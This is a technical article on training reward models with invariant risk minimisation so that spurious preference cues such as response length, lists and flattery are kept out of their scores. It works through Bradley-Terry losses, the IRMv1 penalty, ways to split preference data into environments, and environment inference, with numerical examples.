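# Defining training environments for invariant reward model learning from preference data

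## Reward models, misleading cues and the invariance penalty

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to a chatbot's response to a prompt. Developers train it on human comparisons of responses, then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each comparison, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, two responses and a label recording which one the annotator preferred. Besides differing in quality, preferred responses may be longer, more flattering or more often formatted as lists than rejected ones, and the reward model can learn to score responses by any of these differences.

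Invariant learning is a family of training methods for keeping misleading cues out of a reward model's score. It divides the training data into subsets, called environments, and penalises the model for relying on any cue whose relation to the label changes between environments. How the data are divided therefore determines which cues the method can remove, and preference data can be divided in several ways.

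### From comparisons to scores

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the usual training loss from a model of comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge picks one item over another is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Write each strength as e raised to the power of a score r, and the fraction simplifies to

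P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the responses, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so any part of the score that depends on the prompt alone cancels out. A cue can therefore affect the prediction only if the two responses differ in it.

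The reward difference Δ is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The loss on a pair is −log σ(Δ), which is 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points, 0.69 when the scores are equal and 2.13 when the chosen response trails by two. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the pairs. Doing this on all the data together, with no environments, is pooled training, known in the literature as empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

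### How "longer wins" gets into the score

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives two answers to a question about the health benefits of exercise. The first is: "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The second takes 41 words to list the same three benefits and mentions jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day. Suppose an annotator prefers the second answer because the 30 minutes are useful to know. The label records only which answer won, so a model can lower its loss on this pair either by scoring practical detail more highly or by adding a little to the score for every extra word. Other pairs could distinguish these two rules if short answers with good detail often beat long ones without it. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), citing earlier work, notes that longer responses are over-represented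 among the chosen ones in preference datasets, so much of the data is also consistent with rewarding length.

The effect starts early. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses direct preference optimisation, which applies the same kind of pairwise loss as reward modelling to the language model itself. The paper treats the score as a weighted sum of features. At the first training step, each feature's weight moves in proportion to the average gap in that feature between chosen and rejected responses, so length gains weight immediately if chosen responses are longer on average. A feature with no average gap can also gain weight, provided it rises and falls with true quality.

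A spurious attribute is a property of responses that predicts the label but is not what the developers want the label to measure. The agreement rate is a simple measure of how well it predicts. Among pairs whose responses differ in the attribute, it is the share in which the response with more of the attribute won. In 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, a common training set for open reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the response with a list beat the one without it 65.5% of the time. The agreement rate for jargon was 54.4%. These regularities are real, so a model reduces its loss by exploiting them. If it had no other information, it would minimise the loss by giving lists a bonus of log(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64 points.

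Even a modest bonus decides the ranking every time two answers are otherwise equal. This may partly explain why the reward models and chatbot judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the list version of an answer in 89.5% of cases.

The agreement rate cannot show whether a cue is spurious. Human judges in the same study also liked the lists, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs, compared with more than half for jargon and for vagueness. Length is hard to classify. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often favour detailed answers, which run longer, and that some users ask for length outright. Removing the cue altogether also does harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of removing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than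 doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer response. In tests on mathematics questions in *One Bias After Another* (2026), some recent reward models even penalised correct answers for being wordy.

### Why more comparisons do not help

The natural remedy is to collect more data, which Moya and colleagues tried on artificial data, where they could control everything. Each item had a hidden quality, which alone determined the preference labels, and two sets of features. One set carried information about quality everywhere, while the other, spurious set tracked quality in training but not necessarily afterwards. A fixed random network mixed the two sets so that the reward model could not read them separately. They trained a small neural reward model with the pairwise loss on 2,000 pairs, on 4,000, and so on up to 128,000, and tested it on pairs in which the spurious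 features ran opposite to quality.

Accuracy on that test stayed near 25% even with 64 times as much data. The model ranked the worse item first about three times in four, whereas guessing would do so half the time.

Their theory explains the plateau by dividing the shortfall after deployment into two parts. The first is estimation error, the distance between the model trained on a finite sample and the best model for the training distribution, and it shrinks as data accumulate. The second is the distance between the best model for the training distribution and the best model for the conditions of use, and it does not depend on sample size. More pairs of the same kind bring the trained model closer to the best predictor of the training labels, which uses the cue.

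The proof assumes a linear score and small score differences, but the neural network shows the same pattern without satisfying either assumption. A language model choosing between described hotels shows a milder version of the pattern. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 64% when the researchers reversed the link between quality and irrelevant details such as lobby size. The researchers planted strong correlations in these experiments, so the 25% figure illustrates a severe case and is not an estimate for real preference data.

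Changing the make-up of the data did help. When a quarter of the training pairs were ties, meaning pairs of equal or nearly equal quality that differed in the spurious features and carried a random label, accuracy on the reversed test rose to about 70%. However, somebody has to find or build such pairs. A follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes remedies that modify the training examples, as ties do, from remedies that reshape the training objective. The invariance penalty reshapes the objective. It requires no new pairs, but it does require information about which pairs belong together.

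### One scoring rule for every environment

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) explain the idea in *Invariant Risk Minimization* with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so a classifier can do well using only the ground, but it fails on a cow at the beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, with 80% of the cows on grass in one and 90% in the other. The link between grass and cows is strong in both countries, but its strength varies, which shows that it is unreliable. The animal's shape predicts the label equally well in both. Shuffling the two sets together removes this evidence.

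The same mistake is easy to make with preference data. The Skywork collection merges several earlier datasets, including HelpSteer2, OffsetBias and WildGuard, and pooled training ignores which dataset each pair came from.

The training data is divided into subsets called environments, and the learned relation must stay the same across them. A split is a rule that assigns each preference pair to an environment. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) searches for a representation of the input on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. For a reward model, this means a single scoring rule whose fit to any one environment could not be improved by using the scores differently there.

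The exact requirement is very hard to compute, because checking it in each environment means solving a separate training problem inside the main one. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a shortcut, IRMv1, which fixes the classifier at a single number, w = 1, and measures how far 1 is from the best value in each environment. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) describe the resulting classifier as "approximately locally optimal" in every environment, a weaker condition than the original.

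For preference pairs, w multiplies the reward difference:

Rₑ(w) = average over the pairs in environment e of −log σ(w · Δ)

gₑ = derivative of Rₑ(w) with respect to w, at w = 1

total loss = sum over all environments of ( Rₑ(1) + λ · gₑ² )

Rₑ(1) is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the pairs in environment e. The dummy weight w stays fixed during training and is included only so that the derivative can be taken. If gₑ is negative, scaling up all the score differences would lower the loss in that environment, so the differences are too small; if gₑ is positive, they are too large. The invariance penalty, λ · gₑ², counts both as errors because gₑ is squared, and the developer chooses λ to set how heavily the penalty weighs against accuracy. Training lowers the penalty by changing the reward model's parameters.

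Suppose two environments of equal size have agreement rates for lists of 70% and 90%, and the model's only feature is a bonus b for lists. The derivative is gₑ = b · (σ(b) − pₑ), where pₑ is the agreement rate in environment e. Pooled training fits the average rate of 80%, which gives b = log 4, or about 1.39. At that value the derivative is +0.14 in the first environment, where the bonus is too large, and −0.14 in the second, where it is too small. Only a bonus of zero makes both derivatives zero, and with λ = 100 the best b drops to about 0.015. If the agreement rate is instead 80% in both environments, both derivatives are zero at b = 1.39, so the penalty is zero for any λ and the bonus stays at that value.

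Experiments on text classification support this. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) planted misleading cues in book reviews, news articles and film descriptions, and varied how much each cue's strength differed between two training environments. When the strength was the same in both, IRM was equivalent to pooled training. As the gap widened, accuracy on a test with the cue reversed tended to rise. Across nine combinations of dataset and cue type, IRM beat pooled training on the reversed test by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. It lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data resembling the training set, because it discarded a cue that does predict the label there. The researchers trained only a final linear layer on top of a frozen language model, so the gains may not carry over to a reward model whose weights are all trained. A theorem in *Robust Invariant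 Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) also implies that when the training environments are very similar, the IRMv1 penalty can stay small for a model that relies on a spurious cue, so a very small gap is less safe than these results suggest.

The derivative gₑ is noisy when estimated on a small batch of pairs, and squaring it turns the noise into apparent disagreement. The implementation in *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) splits each environment's examples in half, computes the derivative on each half, and multiplies the two results instead of squaring one.

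### Four candidate splits

The formula leaves open where the environments come from. Four sources are available for preference data.

- A split by source dataset makes each of the collections in the training mix its own environment.
- A split by annotator or collection batch groups the pairs that one person labelled, or that one round of data gathering produced.
- A split by prompt domain separates, say, coding questions from medical ones and from casual conversation.
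- A split by inferred groups leaves the grouping to an algorithm, as when Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, cluster a recommender's training examples by the language model's internal representations of them and then penalise differences between the clusters.

Any of the four can supply the environment labels e that the penalty needs, and the training code will run equally well with each. The penalty's success in removing a given bias depends first on whether the spurious attribute's link to the label changes across the split, which one can often check before training.

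## Theory: what a split must vary and what it must hold fixed

The invariance penalty improves a reward model only if the split meets two conditions. The agreement rate of the spurious attribute must differ between environments, because the penalty responds only to differences. The relation between real quality and the label must be the same in every environment, or the penalty also pushes quality out of the score. Grunenwald and colleagues state the same two assumptions for IRM in general.

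The reasoning predates IRM. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the fact that if a set of variables includes every direct cause of an outcome, the outcome depends on that set in the same way however an experimenter disturbs the rest of the system. The disturbance can be unknown, but it must not act directly on the outcome. In preference data the outcome is the label, so two environments may differ in their prompts, the chatbots that wrote the responses or the style of the responses, but not in how annotators judge quality.

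Choosing what to vary takes knowledge of the subject. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, imagines restaurant reviews in which the words "pizza" and "amazing" both accompany positive verdicts. It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine any who use "amazing" as a complaint. An environment made up of reviewers who dislike pizza would show that "pizza" is unreliable, while "amazing" would still predict a positive verdict, but somebody has to know enough about reviews to look for such an environment. Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Language Modeling*, go further and argue that because nobody knows the causal model behind a body of text, the choice of environments in practice defines which correlations count as spurious. They built two environments that differed only in their use of gendered words, and invariant training then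 produced a less gender-biased language model than ordinary training did. The advantage disappeared once the altered environment reached about 80% of the size of the original, presumably because the pooled data were by then nearly balanced.

### Quality and length in one example

Suppose that in each preference pair, one response is better and one is longer. The better response wins 75% of the time in both environments. The longer response wins 90% of the time in the first environment and 80% in the second, so its pooled rate is 85% if the environments are equally large. The two cues are independent, so whether the better response wins has no bearing on whether the longer one does. Arjovsky and colleagues used the same percentages in a test with handwritten digits, where the digit's shape corresponded to quality and an artificial colour corresponded to length.

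As with the bonus for lists, ordinary training gives each cue a score s equal to the log-odds of its agreement rate p, log(p / (1 − p)). The score for quality is 1.10, and the score for length is 2.20 in the first environment, 1.39 in the second and 1.73 in the pooled data.

To find the penalty on one cue taken alone, multiply its score by the dummy weight w. The reward difference is then +ws in the share p of pairs where the cue agreed with the label and −ws in the rest, and the loss is

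R(w) = −p · log σ(ws) − (1 − p) · log σ(−ws)

Differentiating the two terms gives

R′(w) = p · s · (σ(ws) − 1) + (1 − p) · s · σ(ws) = s · (σ(ws) − p)

which at w = 1 becomes the expression used earlier for lists,

g = s · (σ(s) − p).

The bracketed term is the gap between the win rate the model predicts and the win rate in the environment. The table applies the formula to this split and two worse ones.

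| Split | Cue | Agreement rates | Pooled score s | Derivative in each environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length varies, quality steady | Length | 90% and 80% | 1.73 | −0.087 and +0.087 |
| Length varies, quality steady | Quality | 75% and 75% | 1.10 | 0 and 0 |
| Length steady | Length | 85% and 85% | 1.73 | 0 and 0 |
| Quality varies | Quality | 75% and 65% | 0.85 | −0.042 and +0.042 |

In the good split, only length is penalized. When one model uses both cues with their pooled scores, the two derivatives are −0.058 and +0.058, and a heavy enough penalty leaves a score that rewards quality alone. This lowers accuracy on the training pairs from 85% to 75%. But if the longer response wins only 10% of the time after deployment, the pooled model gets 10% of pairs right, because length outweighs quality whenever they conflict. The quality-only model still gets about 75% right.

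The penalty has to be very heavy here. With λ = 100, the length score falls only from 1.73 to about 0.8, and even with λ = 1,000 it is still about 0.16. In a model whose only feature is the spurious one, that feature's weight shrinks at a much smaller λ. When quality is also available, a larger weight on quality can offset the part of the derivative that the two environments share, so the penalty acts only on the small difference between them.

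Meeting both conditions does not guarantee success either. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found versions of this two-cue problem, with different numbers, in which IRMv1, the practical shortcut, fails. In one, the model minimises squared error, the cue that stands for quality agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the spurious cue agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. Under a very heavy penalty, the model relies on the spurious cue more than the pooled model does. In a test environment where the spurious cue agrees only 10% of the time, the loss is 0.18 for the quality-only rule, 0.28 for pooled training and 0.38 for the penalised model. Adding more environments in which the spurious cue is similarly strong does not help, because the shortcut checks only whether rescaling all the scores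 together would improve the fit, and some rules that use the spurious cue pass that check. Kamath and colleagues found a similar failure with the logistic loss, which reward models use, when the quality cue agrees 95% of the time.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that a linear model needs more environments than there are independent spurious features.

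### When the wrong thing varies

If length agrees with the label 85% of the time on both sides of the split, the penalty does not apply to it, as with lists in the earlier example, and training shows no sign of the problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments do not vary the right factors.

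A random split has this defect for every attribute. If a coin toss assigns each pair to one of two environments of 10,000 pairs, the two agreement rates for length will typically differ by about half a percentage point because of sampling noise.

A split does more damage when quality predicts preference better in one environment than in the other. If the better response wins 75% of the time in one environment and 65% in the other, the penalty discourages the reward model from using quality, as it did with length. If the longer response wins 85% of the time in both environments, a heavy penalty makes the model ignore quality and rely on length, the reverse of what the developer wanted.

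Careless annotation is enough to cause this. If the annotators in the second environment choose at random on 40% of the pairs and otherwise judge as the first group does, the rate drops from 75% to 65%. Arjovsky and colleagues allow the amount of noise in the outcome to vary between environments, but they require the expected outcome, given its causes, to stay the same. Extra noise in a numerical measurement can leave that expectation unchanged, but random choices on a two-way label move it towards 50%. Noise that is equal in all environments is much less harmful. When Grunenwald and colleagues raised the share of wrong labels equally in both environments, IRM's accuracy on the reversed test hardly changed, while that of pooled training collapsed.

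Splitting pairs by a by-product of the judgement, such as annotator confidence, carries the same risk. If a developer puts confident judgements in one environment and close calls in the other, the better response probably wins more often in the first, so the split itself makes the link between quality and preference vary. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting on arbitrary variables can create diversity while destroying the invariance the method is meant to find.

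Finite data cannot be expected to satisfy exact equality. To imitate sampling error, Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the quality cue agreed 75% of the time and changed the rates to 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9%. The strict form of the constraint then gave every input a score of zero. A moderate λ tolerates such deviations but also leaves some of the length score in place. A wide gap in the spurious attribute eases this conflict, because the penalty can then remove the attribute at a lower λ.

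### Length that comes with quality

Length and quality are often linked, although the worked example treats them as separate. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, observe that a complete answer usually needs elaboration, so answers that are both complete and succinct are rare. If a dataset contained none, no method could establish from it whether annotators were rewarding completeness or length. With only a few, the estimate of each effect is very imprecise. A penalty that removes the effect of length on the score then also removes much of the reward for completeness, however well the developer chose the environments.

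An experiment by Grunenwald and colleagues gives an idea of how much accuracy a model can lose when a penalty reduces its reliance on a cue. They inserted actors' names into film reviews, with Morgan Freeman as the positive cue and Adam Sandler as the negative one. The name matched the verdict every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. The language model already had other associations with the names from pretraining. With λ = 100, accuracy on reviews with a misleading name rose from 57.4% to 67.1%, but accuracy on untouched reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. A weaker penalty of λ = 10 gave slightly better overall accuracy than pooled training but left most of the reliance on the names in place. Length probably has more to do with the quality of an answer than an actor's name has with the quality of a film, so removing the influence of length entirely could well reduce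 accuracy more.

### Prompts, responses and labels

Whether a split meets the conditions depends on which part of the data-gathering process it changes. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes the process as a product of three distributions, which in the notation used here is

P(x, A, B, label) = μ(x) · π(A | x) · π(B | x) · p*(label | x, A, B).

Here μ is the distribution of prompts, π is the distribution of a chatbot's responses to a given prompt, and p* is the probability that annotators prefer one response to the other.

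Length can predict the label through p*, if annotators like long answers for their own sake, or through π, if a chatbot's better answers tend to be longer. Suppose annotators care only about quality and the better response wins 75% of the time. If the better response is also the longer one in 90% of one chatbot's pairs and 70% of another's, the longer response wins 70% of the time for the first chatbot and 60% for the second. Splitting by chatbot therefore varies the agreement rate for length without changing how people judge quality, which makes π the safest factor to vary. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) offers some theoretical support for the idea that π matters by itself, showing that even with unlimited data, the best-fitting reward model depends on which chatbot generated the responses.

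Varying p* is riskier. Annotators who differ in their taste for length but agree about quality would make ideal environments, but both judgements are part of p*, and nothing ensures that only the taste for length changes.

The candidate splits change these factors in different combinations. A split by source dataset usually changes all three at once. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared six preference datasets and found that prompts, response styles and labelling policies varied together, so they could not attribute a loss of accuracy between datasets to any one of them. Datasets can also differ in these ways without differing in how often the longer response is chosen. HelpSteer3's prompts are three times as long as UltraFeedback's, and its labels come from human annotators rather than GPT-4, but the longer response is chosen in 56% of pairs in both.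 Using these two datasets as environments would therefore put almost no penalty on using length to predict preference. Pairing a helpfulness dataset with a harmlessness dataset gives a much wider gap, for example 59% in Anthropic's helpfulness data against 34% in RAIL. But "better" means more helpful in one and more responsible in the other, so the relation between quality and the label changes too, and the two datasets can label similar pairs in opposite ways.

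A split by annotator changes only p* if the annotators receive their pairs at random, which they often do not. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that many users write the prompts whose answers they then judge. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and prefer such answers, so a split between experts and lay users changes all three factors. A split by collection batch mainly changes π if the developer replaced the chatbot between rounds and kept everything else the same. New annotators or revised instructions would also change p*.

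A split by prompt domain changes μ directly. It also changes the responses, since coding questions and requests for poems get different kinds of answers. Even the same annotators may want different things from code than from poems. A split by inferred groups may not correspond to any of the factors, because an algorithm may form the groups from a model's own errors.

Researchers can isolate a factor when they control the data collection. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) changed the prompts by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles, with the same labellers for both. To change the responses, it generated new answers to UltraFeedback prompts with two versions of Llama 3 and had GPT-4 label them under UltraFeedback's protocol. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*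 (2023) shifted prompts and responses separately and then together. Both papers used the shifts to test reward models, but the same methods could produce training environments.

### What cancels within a pair

Changing μ affects a reward model less than it would affect an ordinary classifier, because any part of the score that depends only on the prompt cancels out of the reward difference, and therefore out of the loss and the penalty. The topic of a prompt cannot by itself help a reward model predict which response won, even if topics are unevenly distributed across environments, whereas a photograph's background can help a classifier guess "cow".

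Preference pairs also avoid a problem that Grunenwald and colleagues describe for ordinary classification. The problem arises when the label shapes the text, as a film's genre shapes its description. If one environment then contains more thrillers than another, the best classifier differs between them, even if thriller descriptions read the same in both. Randomizing the order of the responses in each pair prevents this kind of imbalance in preference labels, because the first and second responses are then equally likely to win.

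Prompt features can still mislead a model through their interaction with response features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that such interactions are the normal case and illustrate them with conciseness. Let z be how concise a response is and γ the best level for the task, and let the reward be β(z − γ)² with β negative, so that it peaks at γ. The reward difference between A and B is then

β · (z_A − z_B) · (z_A + z_B − 2γ).

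The more concise response wins when the pair's average conciseness is below γ and loses when it is above. Suppose γ is 0.8 for summaries and 0.3 for creative writing. If the two responses have conciseness 0.7 and 0.5, their average is 0.6, so the more concise one wins if the task is a summary and loses if it is a story.

In a split by task, the agreement rate for conciseness would therefore change sharply, and the penalty would push conciseness out of the score, although annotators want it in one task and not in the other. The interaction between expertise and jargon in the medical example is more harmful, because a model trained on those pairs could learn to reward jargon on specialised topics for every reader, including patients. The penalty is computed the same way in both cases, so the developer has to decide which interactions to keep.

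### Testing a split before training

A developer can check both conditions with a small regression before training a reward model. For every pair, the developer computes the difference between the two responses in each attribute of interest, such as the logarithm of the word count, the presence of a list or a rating for flattery. The developer also computes the difference in a measure of quality that does not come from the label, such as an automatic check of the final answer in mathematics or ratings from a second panel. Then, separately in each environment, the developer fits a logistic regression with no intercept that predicts the label from these differences. This is a Bradley-Terry model with named features, and its coefficients correspond to the scores s in the worked example.

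The regression is worth running both with and without the quality measure. In the example of the two chatbots, the longer response won 70% of the time in one environment and 60% in the other, even though the annotators were indifferent to length. Without the quality measure, the length coefficient differs between the environments, as it would for a reward model that cannot recognise quality directly. With the measure, the coefficient is zero in both, which shows that the variation comes from the responses and not from the annotators' tastes.

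Each coefficient needs a confidence interval. In the main example, with 2,000 pairs per environment, the 95% intervals for the length coefficient are 2.20 ± 0.17 and 1.39 ± 0.13. The difference is 0.81 ± 0.21, so the coefficient clearly varies between environments. With 100 pairs per environment, the intervals widen to ± 0.75 and ± 0.57, and the same real difference could be mistaken for chance. If many pairs share a prompt or an annotator, the usual formula makes the intervals too narrow, and resampling whole prompts or annotators gives more accurate ones.

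Peters and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a formal method. For each set of candidate variables, they test whether one regression fits every environment with the same coefficients and error distribution, and they keep only the variables that appear in every set that passes. When the environments are too alike to separate causes from other correlates, so many sets pass that no variable appears in all of them, and the method identifies no causes, whereas IRMv1 returns the pooled model.

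Stability of the quality coefficient across environments is the harder condition to establish, because finding no significant difference between two coefficients is weak evidence that they are equal. In the main example, 2,000 pairs per environment give a difference in the quality coefficient of 0 ± 0.21. Within that interval, the better response could still win 75% of the time in one environment and almost 79% in the other, so ruling out a gap of that size takes more pairs.

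## Theory: inferring a split when no labels are given

Environment inference tries to construct environments when the data contains prompts, responses and preference labels but no environment labels. This can happen when a developer merges several datasets and loses the record of where each pair came from. The method takes a trained model, called the reference model, and searches for the split of the data into two groups in which that model most violates invariance. If the reference model rewards length, length should predict the preference label very differently in the two groups, and a new model trained with the invariance penalty should learn not to use length.

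### Searching for the worst split

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) set out the best-known version in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, usually shortened to EIIL. It has five steps.

1. Train a reference model, normally by pooled training.
2. Freeze it, and give each training example i a random number qᵢ between 0 and 1, the probability that the example belongs to the first of two environments.
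3. Adjust all the qᵢ by gradient ascent until the IRMv1 penalty of the frozen model is as large as possible.
4. Place each example in one environment or the other by a coin toss weighted by its qᵢ.
5. Train a new model from scratch on the two environments, using IRM or another method that needs environment labels.

The probabilities, called soft assignments, are there for practical reasons. With N examples there are 2ᴺ ways to form two groups, far too many to try, but the penalty changes smoothly with the qᵢ. The losses in the two environments are

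R₁(w) = (1/N) · sum over i of qᵢ · ℓᵢ(w)

R₂(w) = (1/N) · sum over i of (1 − qᵢ) · ℓᵢ(w)

where ℓᵢ(w) is the loss on example i after multiplying the reference model's output by the dummy weight w. Step 3 maximises |R₁′(1)| + |R₂′(1)|. This reverses IRM training: the model stays fixed, and the environments change to raise the penalty.

### Proposition 1

Proposition 1, the paper's main theoretical result, covers data with one valuable feature and one spurious feature. If the reference model uses only the spurious feature, the split that most violates invariance puts examples where that feature agrees with the label in one environment and examples where it disagrees in the other.

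Violation here means the difference in average label between the two environments, among examples that the reference model scores alike. With a reference model that looks only at length, among the pairs in which response A is longer, A always won in the first environment and always lost in the second. The probability that A won is therefore 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, which is the largest possible difference between two probabilities.

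By the same measure, the 90% and 80% groups in the length example differ by only 0.1. Creager and colleagues calculate the same figure for the standard coloured-digit data and conclude that its hand-made environments are not the most informative available. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that in one linear setting, the data needed to recover the invariant features falls with the square of how much the spurious features vary between environments. They conclude that a few diverse environments can be more useful than many similar ones.

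*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) analyses the same split with normally distributed features. The spurious feature predicts the correct label in one group and the wrong label in the other, so any weight on it that helps in the first group hurts in the second.

Proposition 1 assumes a reference model that has learned only the spurious feature. Training on the pooled data sometimes produces such a model, but a developer who does not know the spurious feature cannot easily check whether it has.

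### What the split looks like for preference pairs

Creager and colleagues worked on classification. The preference-pair version given here is derived from their formulas and does not appear in their paper.

Let Δᵢ be the reference model's reward difference on pair i. The loss is −log σ(w · Δᵢ), and its derivative at w = 1 is

cᵢ = Δᵢ · (σ(Δᵢ) − 1).

The bracket is always negative. If the reference model ranks the pair correctly, Δᵢ is positive and cᵢ is negative. If it ranks the pair wrongly, both factors are negative and cᵢ is positive. The quantity to maximise is

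(1/N) · ( |sum of qᵢ · cᵢ| + |sum of (1 − qᵢ) · cᵢ| ),

which can never exceed the average of |cᵢ|. It reaches that value only when neither environment mixes positive and negative cᵢ, because opposite signs cancel. The worst split therefore separates the pairs that the reference model ranks correctly from the pairs that it ranks wrongly.

A faster version of EIIL sorts examples into bins by the reference model's output and, within each bin, puts examples with one label in the first environment and the rest in the second. For a preference pair, the label records whether response A or response B won. If the responses are ordered at random, the split is random too. If A is always the response that the reference model prefers, the label records whether the model was right, and the binned version separates correct rankings from errors, as the original does. Creager and colleagues used binning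 on about 269,000 online comments, and it also separated the reference model's errors from its correct predictions.

To infer environments from preference data, a developer can train a reward model and treat the pairs it ranks incorrectly as a second environment. This requires no elaborate search.

### When the errors follow length, and when they follow quality

In the length example, the longer response wins 85% of the pooled pairs and, independently, the better response wins 75%. When the two cues conflict, the pooled model prefers the longer response, so its errors are exactly the pairs in which the shorter response won.

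Now suppose the longer response wins only 65% of the time. The score for length falls to 0.62, below the 1.10 for quality, so quality determines the prediction whenever the two conflict, and the errors are the pairs in which the worse response won. The table gives the two inferred environments in each case, for 10,000 pairs.

| Pooled rate for length | Environment | Pairs | Longer response won | Better response won |
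|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | Ranked correctly | 8,500 | 100% | 75% |
| 85% | Ranked wrongly | 1,500 | 0% | 75% |
| 65% | Ranked correctly | 7,500 | 65% | 100% |
| 65% | Ranked wrongly | 2,500 | 65% | 0% |

When length agrees with the label in 85% of pairs, the split is excellent. Quality is equally reliable in both environments, while length always agrees with the label in one and never in the other. The training loss averages within each environment and then adds the two averages, so the 1,500 pairs where length disagrees with the label have the same total weight as the 8,500 where it agrees. With this weighting, length agrees with the label half the time, and the best length score is zero even without a penalty. The hand-made split, in which length agreed with the label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, still left a length score of about 0.16 at λ = 1,000.

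When the longer response is preferred in 65% of training pairs, the same procedure produces a model that ignores quality and relies on length. This model ranks 65% of the training pairs correctly, compared with 75% for the pooled model. If the longer response is preferred only 10% of the time after deployment, the new model's accuracy falls to 10%, while the pooled model's stays at 75%.

The change happens where the two rates cross, at 75%, and nothing in the training run reveals it. Creager and colleagues saw the same reversal on coloured digits when they reduced the label noise until shape predicted the label better than colour. The rates measured in real preference data, such as 65.5% for lists in Skywork and 56% for length in HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback, are not reassuring, because if a reward model has learned quality reasonably well, few of its errors would probably come from either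 cue alone.

Several weak cues can still outweigh quality when combined. Suppose quality agrees with the label 75% of the time, length 70% and lists 65%, all independently. Their pooled scores are 1.10, 0.85 and 0.62, so any two cues outweigh the third and the model follows the majority. Quality agrees with the label on 86% of the pairs the model ranks correctly and 37% of those it ranks incorrectly. The rates are 81% and 28% for length, and 77% and 23% for lists. Each cue's agreement rate differs by about 50 percentage points between the two groups, so the penalty provides no basis for treating quality differently from the others.

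Even a reference model that uses only length can produce a bad split if length and quality are related. Suppose annotators care only about quality and pick the better response 75% of the time, and the better response is the longer one in 70% of pairs. The better response then wins in 88% of the pairs where the longer response won, but in only 56% of the pairs where the shorter one won. Splitting the pairs by whether length agrees with the label therefore also splits them by how well quality predicts the label.

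Developers have some control over the inferred split through their choice of reference model. On photographs of birds against land or water backgrounds, Creager and colleagues got better environments from a partly trained reference model, and they suspect that such a model relies on easy features like background colour. Moya and colleagues' analysis of the first training step suggests something similar for length, so a reward model that is stopped early or is very small might make more of its errors because of length. A developer could also write a reference model that scores only length, but this requires knowing the attribute in advance, which environment inference was supposed to make unnecessary.

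Repeating the procedure to remove further biases is risky. In the 85% case, the first round leaves a model that uses only quality. If that model becomes the reference for a second round, its errors are the pairs in which the worse response won, and the second round removes the model's use of quality.

### Mislabelled and hard pairs

Some pairs end up among the errors because their labels are wrong. Suppose the reference model ranks 85% of pairs correctly when the labels are right, and 10% of the labels are then flipped at random. A flipped label usually turns a correct ranking into an apparent error, so about 39% of the pairs in the error environment have flipped labels, compared with about 2% in the other. The split therefore concentrates evenly spread label noise in one environment, where it weakens or reverses the link between quality and preference.

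Hard pairs are also concentrated there, for a similar reason. If a fifth of the pairs are toss-ups and the model ranks 90% of the others correctly, toss-ups make up 56% of the errors but only 12% of the correct rankings. The soft version of the search is less sensitive to them than a plain list of errors, because a pair with a reward difference near zero has a cᵢ near zero and hardly affects the penalty. Its qᵢ may stay close to its random starting value. The soft version doesn't reduce the influence of wrong labels in this way, because a pair that the model confidently ranks against its label has a large cᵢ.

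*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flags training examples whose classification is fragile. This differs from listing errors, but both methods aim to find the examples that go against the spurious cue. On the bird photographs, it found 70.4% of the birds on the "wrong" background. However, only 169 of the 462 photographs it flagged were of that kind. The other 293 showed birds on their usual background whose classification happened to be fragile. Preference labels are probably much noisier than bird species labels, so the share of irrelevant pairs could well be higher.

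### Two explanations for the same data

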